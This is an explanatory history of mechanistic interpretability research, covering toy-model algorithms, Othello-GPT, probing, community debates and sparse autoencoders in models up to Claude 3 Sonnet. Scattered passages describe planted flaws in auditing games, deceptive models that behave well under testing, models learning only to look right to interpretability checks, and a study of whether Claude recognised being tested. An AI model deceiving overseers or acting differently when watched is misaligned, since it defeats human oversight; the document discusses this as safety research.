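For 10 and 3, the extra factor is |cos 105°|, or 0.26, so the right answer gets a much lower score than it would from the first algorithm, the *Clock*. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. The network needs other circles to cover such cases.

The Pizza algorithm appeared in a transformer whose attention weights were constant. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, while the Clock needs to multiply one input by another, which attention can do. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. As they gradually strengthened attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Some networks used several imperfect Pizzas at once,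 and others used neither algorithm.

The two networks used different algorithms despite having the same task and training data, which counts against the claim that similar circuits form in different networks. The result also shows that examining only the embeddings can mislead, because both networks arrange their numbers in circles and would have appeared to use the same algorithm.

### A board inside a game model

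In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on sequences represents the situation that produced them. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Each of its 60 tokens names a square, and nothing in its training described the board or the rules. The moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the model had no strategy to copy, and Othello has far too many possible games to memorise.

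Nanda found the board as directions in the model's activations by looking for "mine" and "theirs", after linear methods had failed for black and white. To see why this worked, let x be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move if t · x = 1. If the model stores t · x, recovering the colour means multiplying by t, which no weighted sum of activations can do. Storing the board this way also suits the model's task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same on every turn.

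*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied the same trained model that Li's team had released. Finding the board in the model's activations is a smaller achievement than finding a circuit, because a full explanation would also have to show, from the weights, how the layers compute which discs each move flips.

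## How a research community formed and met an older one, 2018 to 2024

Many of the people who traced circuits in 2022 and 2023 were new to language models, and some were new to machine learning. They often entered the field because they thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and they learned from online guides, short courses and forums. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. The two groups shared several methods but had little contact until 2023.

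### The case for interpretability as safety research

In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. The account came out of long discussions between them, but Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warned that the interpretation was his own. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) He listed four uses in Olah's order of importance:

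- *Auditing.* Developers examine a model before release and start again if it has learned something dangerous.
- *Deliberate design.* Engineers who know why a model works can plan the next one instead of proceeding by trial and error.
- *Feedback on process.* Trainers reward a model for how it reaches an answer, as a teacher marks a student's working.
- *Microscope AI.* People train a model only to predict, then study what it has learned and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI that acts on its own.

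Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress at auditing with a game. One researcher altered a network, for example to make it label images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to find the alteration using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic later played a similar game with a language model. One team planted a flaw, and Amodei reported in April 2025 that several other teams had found it, some with help from interpretability tools.

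Olah and his co-authors pointed out in 2018 that feedback on process is risky, because a model rewarded for looking right on the inside may learn only to look right. In 2025, Amodei advised treating interpretability like a hidden exam and being very hesitant to train production models on its results, because the exam would then no longer be independent.

Olah also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, until they reached about human level and their concepts became alien. He thought weaker models lacked the capacity for clear concepts and used confused ones instead. InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, but Zimmermann and his colleagues later found no further improvement in newer classifiers, at least for single neurons.

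He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already studied other kinds of circuits, along with machine learning researchers who couldn't afford to train large models. But many recruits came from the audience Hubinger was writing for.

### Guides, courses and grants

After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote a glossary, reading lists and a long catalogue of open problems for beginners. In 2022 he also released TransformerLens, a free Python library that loads open models such as GPT-2 and lets the user read or change their activations. With it, outsiders could do much of what Anthropic's staff did with Garcon, though only on models with public weights.

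Redwood Research ran machine learning bootcamps for people interested in AI safety. In the winter of 2022–23 it added a programme in which newcomers looked for circuits in small language models. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, started in 2021 and became a main way for people from outside machine learning to enter the field.

Interpretability was very popular on these courses. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of ARENA, another safety course, in June 2023 were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the group Apart Research drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Segerie taught similar courses and thought he had steered too many students towards the subject.

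Until mid-2023, the new community posted most of its results on blogs and on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and discussed them on Slack, on Discord or at invitation-only workshops. The language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described these habits in *Mechanistic?*. Some members argued against publishing because they feared that a better understanding of models would help companies build more dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

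The field was still small in April 2024, when Anthropic estimated that it had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide. Anthropic's own team held 17 of them, after hiring ten people in 2023. By September 2025 Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put the number of researchers in the hundreds, up from a handful five years earlier. The two estimates probably aren't directly comparable, since many students and volunteers have no full-time position.

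*Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a search of the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" found three papers from 2022, nine from 2023 and 23 from 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963 from 2024 alone. The database doesn't cover blogs or forums, so the first search missed much of the field's output.

### The older community

In about 2016, before transformers existed, language researchers began publishing focused studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

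Much of this research would look familiar to anyone who studies circuits. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive. Others looked for neurons that encoded syntax or bias, and many checked their findings by changing the activations. Some researchers objected early on that nobody could explain a large model by combining explanations of its individual neurons.

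Attention was another popular subject, because attention weights seem to show which words a model is using. In 2019 several groups found heads in transformers whose attention followed grammatical relations, and some intervened on such heads to confirm that they mattered. The same year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, since very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this depended on what "explanation" meant. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing, without being *faithful* to what the model does. This distinction came up again when researchers argued over how to score circuits.

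### What a probe can show

The older community's best-known method is *probing*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's activations. To find out whether a language model records if a noun is plural, they run it on many sentences and save the vector h at each noun. They then train the probe to compute

p(plural) = sigmoid(u · h + c),

adjusting only u and c and leaving the model alone. Finally they test it on nouns it hasn't seen. If it does well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the answer. A more powerful probe might itself be a neural network, and a *sparse* probe may use at most k neurons, which helps to locate the information but can miss neurons that matter.

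Researchers compared probes at different layers and found that lower layers tend to hold local information, such as a word's part of speech, while higher layers hold more of the sentence's structure. But they soon found that a probe's good score could be misleading.

One problem is that the probe may learn the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check that gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise them. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 92 per cent, while a simple one scores 96 and 70. The simple probe is better evidence about the model because it memorises less, although it scores slightly lower on parts of speech. Some badly designed experiments seemed to extract more from random vectors than from a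 trained network's activations, much as some saliency maps looked convincing on random networks.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. A model might have a neuron that records whether the noun is plural but has outgoing weights of zero. The probe would score perfectly, yet deleting the neuron would not change the model's output. Language researchers therefore began to remove or alter the information a probe had found and check whether the model's behavior changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite examples from 2018 and 2021.

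These problems reappeared under other names. The logit lens is in effect a probe whose weights come from the model's last step, and critics again objected that it gives an incomplete account of causes. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without labels, but their features need the same causal tests. The old argument about how powerful a probe should be also recurred in work on Othello-GPT, though Li's team and Nanda both tested for causation by changing the model's internal representation of the board.

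Probes have since become popular again. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to separate his work from saliency maps. Shortly before he left Google in 2018, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject, and Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to look again. The name marked a real difference in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method, but a much smaller one in language research, where people were already studying neurons, attention heads and activations.

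As more people used the word, its meaning spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

| Meaning | Research it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any work on a network's activations or weights |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

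The 2020 patching experiments by Vig and by Geiger, for example, are mechanistic in both technical senses but not in the narrow cultural one. A forum post that describes training a probe, without testing whether the information it detects affects the model's output, can be mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense but not in the narrow technical one. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work, including the account of induction heads.

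In his guide for beginners, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste rather than strictly defining it. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the method of editing facts that Meng and colleagues developed alongside their patching experiments. By 2024 mechanistic researchers had also taken up gradient-based attribution, a relative of the saliency maps that the name was meant to exclude. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, remarked that the difference seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network. On this evidence he was largely right, though the original contrast was technical.

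### The charge of rediscovery

When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences in 2023, language researchers complained publicly that this work presented old ideas as new. Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper on reading and controlling a model's representations ignored about five years of research. Shauli Ravfogel said that, apart from the use of an autoencoder, many of the claims in another piece had appeared elsewhere.

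Nanda's guide credited patching to Meng's 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to language models in 2020, and one of them had published at BlackboxNLP. Popular reading lists for newcomers began with papers from 2021 or 2022, so someone who followed them would probably not have learned of the 2020 work.

Defenders replied that mechanistic work went into more detail, and some thought that restating an old idea in new terms could be productive. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on interpretability, agreed that it sometimes is, but argued in a forum comment that the safety community's work on superposition had caused confusion and insularity between generations of researchers. The charge doesn't fit the account of induction heads, which excited language researchers as well. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, whereas this account explained how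 two heads work together.

Publishing rules helped keep the two communities apart. The ACL restricted when authors could post papers online before review, which discouraged researchers who were used to sharing results immediately. It dropped the restriction only in 2024. Belinkov had already invited mechanistic researchers to submit to language conferences. In December 2023 BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda conceded that his community had made little effort to publish at specialist language venues.

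The mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference, had organisers from both communities, including Nanda, Geiger and the language researcher Mor Geva. By 2025 BlackboxNLP was running a competition to find circuits. But relations with academia were sometimes difficult. Amodei mentioned reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed to be pretexts, and called this self-defeating if true.

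Many language researchers now call their own work "mechanistic." Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the money and student interest that came with the label. They warn that sharing it can hide a division that still leads researchers to duplicate one another's work.

### Whether the work makes AI safer

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the safety community. Casper published a series of forum posts in 2023 on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, and discussed them on AXRP that May. He wanted people to judge interpretability tools by whether they helped engineers find and fix faults, and to compare them with every other method that could do the same. He thought circuit research had achieved little by that standard. It took a lot of expert labour, and its best-known successes involved tasks so simple that a person could guess the algorithm in advance.

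One of Casper's examples was the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Suppose Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. Bob then gives the skates to someone. Crossing out every repeated name leaves "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly prefers "Charlie", so the model must have another way to handle such passages. Wang and colleagues had studied only sentences built on a few templates, so the example doesn't refute their result, but it shows how little of the model's ability their result covers. Casper praised the work on curve detectors and modular addition as thorough. He objected mainly to how much of the field's effort went into exploratory studies of this kind.

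Segerie went further that August and argued that nearly every proposed use of interpretability had a better alternative. He doubted that listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones would work as many researchers hoped. A feature that responds to guns doesn't show whether the model is dangerous or merely recognises guns. Deception might arise from several parts that are harmless separately, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power might not contain a plan for doing so. He thought people would do better to keep models reasoning in readable English and monitor what the models wrote.

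He also doubted that interpretability could predict what future models would do, because researchers had noticed both the sudden improvement in copying and grokking by measuring performance, and had explained them only afterwards. That is fair in both cases, though the explanation of grokking later led other researchers to predict new effects correctly.

Replying to Segerie's post, the safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science, arguing that nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will make possible. His point applies to any basic research, so it can't settle how many safety researchers should work on this subject instead of another. In a later review of his own post, Segerie was more optimistic about progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He also withdrew most of his worry that the research would do harm, but still couldn't name a mechanistic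 technique that beat older methods on a realistic task.

### "MRI for AI" and its critics

Amodei made the opposite case in April 2025. He argued that testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to detect deception, since a deceptive model would try to behave well, and that looking inside the model could provide an independent check. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and said he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive before interpretability reached these goals.

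A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called the whole approach mistaken in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He and Laura Hiscott compared large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubted that anyone could compress the terabytes of weights in a leading model into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the rare cases where accidents happen.

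They also listed methods that had disappointed. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but a different pattern appeared when they tried another collection of sentences. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

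The Chinchilla result is strong evidence that the work is slow and its explanations are partial. Other items on the list are weaker evidence. For instance, the list includes saliency maps, but Olah had distinguished his own work from them. He also had not promised short explanations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, without explaining how the network computes them. Hendrycks had helped to develop it, and Belinkov had criticised the paper that introduced it for ignoring earlier research.

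Christopher Potts, a language researcher at Stanford and one of Geiger's co-authors from 2020, defended analysis on more general grounds. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he answered the view that AI is a branch of engineering and can do without deeper understanding. He granted that people might reasonably avoid investing too much in interpretability, but thought anyone who held back should hope that others were pursuing it. He prepared these remarks for a meeting held by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire.

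### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's change of mind was the most consequential. By then he led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and in the September 2025 interview he said he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems were thinking. Wiblin summed up this view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". DeepMind had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders that March, after disappointing tests.

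In December the team announced that it had moved from reverse engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models that stands in for a safety goal. It advises them to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only if those fail. It also allows for curiosity-driven work, as long as researchers set a time limit and check the work's value on a proxy task at the end.

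In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. He pointed out that *steering*, which just adds a vector to the model's activations, had worked better there than more complicated methods. This supports trying simple methods first. It is weaker evidence against reverse engineering, because steering can change what a model does without explaining why.

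A commenter under the announcement restated Ngo's objection more strongly, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of a theory they hadn't yet invented. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later blog post, argues more specifically that interpretability methods require more resources than black-box methods, so if researchers judge both by the same score, they will keep whatever raises the score and drop whatever only improves understanding. The post's example is a recent method that puts a model's activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be made up.

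The field's history partly supports this complaint. A time limit with a proxy task at the end would probably have stopped the work on curve detectors, which much of the later research on circuits built on.

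## Sparse autoencoders in small models, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 researchers began using sparse autoencoders to address superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns feature directions from a model's recorded activations, without being given a list of features to look for. By October 2023 researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from small language models, and these features were usually much easier to describe than neurons.

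### Dictionary learning before language models

Mathematicians call the general problem *dictionary learning*, which means finding a list of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector in a large set is close to a sum of only a few of those directions. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field did this with small patches of natural photographs. The directions they found looked like short edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex. A year later they used a dictionary with more directions than the patches had dimensions, and suggested that the brain might do the same.

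In compressed sensing, the dictionary is already known, and the task is to find the few active directions. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, so signal processing researchers often penalised the total size of the coefficients instead of the number of nonzero ones. Sparse autoencoders use the same penalty.

Language researchers had applied these ideas to word embeddings before transformers became common, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) credits one such group with using a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and two colleagues learned a single dictionary for the residual stream across all of BERT's layers. Later accounts disagree about whether that dictionary was large enough to undo superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* says it had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions, while *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht,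 2024) says it had more.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of a layer's activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns it into a longer list f with one activation per feature:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

x′ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. W_e, b_e and b_d are learned too, and training minimises

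L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using little total activation, which leaves most features at 0. The columns of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but stores three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: Arabic text at (1, 0), DNA sequences at (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code at (−0.5, −0.87). A stretch of DNA with strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.73). If the biases are 0 and the encoder uses the same three directions, the calculation is

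| Feature | Direction · x | After ReLU | Contribution to x′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| DNA | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Code | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary made of the two axes and their opposites could also rebuild x, but with activations of 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 2.73λ. Training therefore favours directions along which the data lie, although the loss has no term for meaning.

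The penalty also makes activations too small. If the DNA feature has activation f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the autoencoder gives 1.5 instead of 2, and with λ = 4 the feature disappears. A larger λ makes the lists of active features shorter and easier to read, but the reconstruction less accurate. Dictionary size is also a compromise, because a small dictionary has to merge several features into one direction and a large one takes more data and computing power to train.

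As in the toy models of superposition, features interfere when several are active together. If Arabic and DNA both have strength 1, the encoder in the example gives each a strength of 0.5. More elaborate algorithms could do better, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such algorithms might recover features that the model itself has no way to use. The simple encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

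### The first results, on invented features

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from twice as many random feature directions as dimensions, with some features more common than others and some tending to occur together. They then checked how closely the autoencoder's dictionary matched those directions. It recovered nearly all of them, which slightly surprised the researchers because they had thought it might find another set that rebuilt the data equally well.

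The value of λ had to fall within a range they called the "Goldilocks zone", whose upper limit was nearly ten times its lower limit. Dictionaries up to eight times the necessary size still worked well. Because the true features of a language model are unknown, the three also looked for signs of good settings that did not depend on knowing them. For example, two dictionaries of different sizes should contain similar directions if both are large enough, since both should have found the same true features, whereas incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways.

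On a six-layer language model, these signs conflicted. Dictionaries of different sizes had rather different contents, and the team could not tell whether it had found real features. It tentatively suggested that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might store over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, which readers took too seriously, and strongly suspected that the team had trained the autoencoders too briefly.

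The report mattered mostly because it showed others that a very simple method might be enough. The groups that arrived at sparse autoencoders worked in parallel but not independently, since Sharkey supervised the next project and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had commented on a draft of the report.

### Labels written by GPT-4

A dictionary with thousands of features raises a practical problem, because somebody has to work out what each one means. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, proposed giving this job to GPT-4. The OpenAI team applied its method to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL:

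1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token given as a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
2. In a separate session, GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some other text, and guesses the neuron's activation at every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses s and the true activations a,

r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)²),

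where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are no help.

The team often scored a neuron on a mixture of random texts and texts that activated it strongly, because a neuron that rarely activates may not activate at all in a random sample. The team also tried a causal score, which puts the guessed activations into GPT-2 and measures how much its predictions change. The causal score took too much computation to use widely, but it agreed reasonably well with the correlation.

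Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of 0.15. Just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that most of these were not very interesting. Explanations written by people scored poorly too, so GPT-4 was not the only problem. In one layer, the team repeatedly asked GPT-4 to explain a direction and then adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better. The average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. The procedure optimised the score itself, which makes the figure less impressive, but it did show that short descriptions fit some directions in the layer far better than they fit its neurons.

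An explanation can score highly and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. Only 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. For example, GPT-4 might explain a neuron that responds to "2000" as responding to "2000 and 2001". This mistake would lower the score only if "2001" appeared in the ten short texts used for scoring. Huang and colleagues also swapped these neurons' activations between prompts and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their explanations.

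Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that GPT-4's guesses averaged 0.160 on 400 of the neurons, while a rule that ignored the explanations scored 0.227. The rule used the order of the texts, since OpenAI's files list the five with the strongest activations first. The size of a score is therefore weak evidence of an explanation's quality. Chen did not show that rankings based on such scores are wrong, and the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders used the scores mainly to compare features with neurons.

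### Features in Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They studied the residual streams of two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their autoencoder used one set of directions for both the encoder and the decoder, which is simpler than giving each its own. Training took under an hour on a single graphics processor.

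GPT-4 wrote the explanations and the cheaper GPT-3.5 predicted the activations from them. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the features scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary, unselected, which gives a fair idea of their quality. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and one for parts of people's names scored 0.33, but "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no explanation.

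Other evidence did not depend on labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, and patched in features, one after another, from a sentence with a different name. They needed fewer patches to change the output by a given amount than with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. When they removed a feature that responded to certain apostrophes, the logit that fell most was the one for "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

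But the features left out a good deal of the information in the activations. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never activated.

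### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published their results three weeks later, in October. They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up when neurons remained mixed even in models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common contexts each determine a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one context, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, so ordinary language-model training will produce it.

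They therefore trained autoencoders on 8 billion MLP activation vectors from an ordinary transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team concentrated on one with 4,096. During training, they periodically found features that had stopped activating and restarted them on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 hardly ever did.

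One feature responds to Arabic script. The team could test it rigorously because a computer can recognise Arabic characters:

- *Specificity.* Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. The share is 25 per cent at the weakest activations and 98 per cent at the strong ones.
- *Sensitivity.* The feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script. It misses some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where another feature for Arabic takes over.
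- *Effect.* The feature raises the logits of Arabic characters, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them. When the team held it at its maximum after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model's continuation changed accordingly.
- *Difference from neurons.* The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of foreign languages, with Arabic as a tiny part. Anyone studying only neurons would have missed the feature.

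The most convincing test is of the features' effects on the model's output, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the model uses the activations. If the dictionary only reflected patterns in the text, there would be no reason to expect its features to have sensible effects on the output.

The team had chosen features that were easy to check, so it also needed a fairer sample. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak as well as strong activations, to avoid a flaw in the earlier SoLU ratings. On a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one rater who was on the team, but his personal standards are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

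Features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests, this time with Claude writing and testing the explanations. But a control experiment showed that these scores prove little. The team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its features had a higher median score than those of the real model, because many responded to a single token, which is very easy to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similar scores for random and trained transformers across a range of sizes. Jermyn's ratings, by contrast, were higher for the trained model, partly because they counted whether a feature's effect on the output made sense.

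The team was least sure how much of the layer it had explained. When it replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit it got from the MLP layer, and the largest dictionary raised this to 94.5 per cent. These figures overstate the method's success because the baseline is a model with no MLP layer, and because they include every feature, even those that nobody could interpret.

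### Features that split

The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one for base64 data. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One activated more on letters and another more on digits, but the third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. No one had thought to look for such a feature. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more for base64, and a still larger one had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts.

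Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*. They conjectured that the model has a large set of true features in tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster while a larger one separates its members. If so, researchers could choose a level of detail without knowing the right number of features. The split features differed in their effects. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing made the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

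However, the penalty may cause some of the splitting. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" in two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. The penalty is 2λ if the dictionary uses two separate features, but only 1.41λ if it uses one combined feature for "the" in physics, which points halfway between the two directions and rebuilds the same vector. A large dictionary will therefore tend to contain the combination even if the model represents the two separately. The team acknowledged this possibility, but thought some combinations were real, because a model can make sharper predictions by treating "the" in physics as its own case than by adding up separate predictions for "the" and for physics.

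### Agreement between models

To test whether the features were accidents of one training run, the team trained another transformer with different random starting weights and looked for the closest match to each feature. The Arabic feature and its match had a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation was 0.72 for all features, compared with 0.46 for neurons, though having eight times as many features as neurons to choose from may have raised the features' median a little. The two models also had the same design and training data, so the result supports only a weak form of the universality claim from *Zoom In*. But some features, including the one for base64, resembled neurons that the team had seen in its earlier SoLU models.

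Neel Nanda repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and also found that many features were interpretable. In his autoencoder, the direction used to detect a feature and the direction used to represent it had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, which suggests that Cunningham's group lost something by using one direction for both. More than half of his features almost never activated, and nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

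The obvious next step was to try the method on a larger model, and the main obstacle was cost. An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, trained on a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights. Bricken and colleagues thought that training one might cost more than training the language model, but they now regarded much of the remaining work as an engineering problem, the kind large AI companies were good at solving.

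## Sparse autoencoders in production models and what later tests found, from 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were already using. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar work on their own models by August. These features later helped researchers trace some of the steps a large model takes to answer a question, but the features did worse than much simpler methods at some practical tasks. Nobody knows what share of a model's features the sparse autoencoders found.

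### Millions of features from Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

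Many of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. These dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working features.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other landmarks. It also activated on images of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each language.

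To test how the feature affected behaviour, the team clamped it at ten times its highest normal activation while Claude answered questions. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a public version of the experiment online for 24 hours (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

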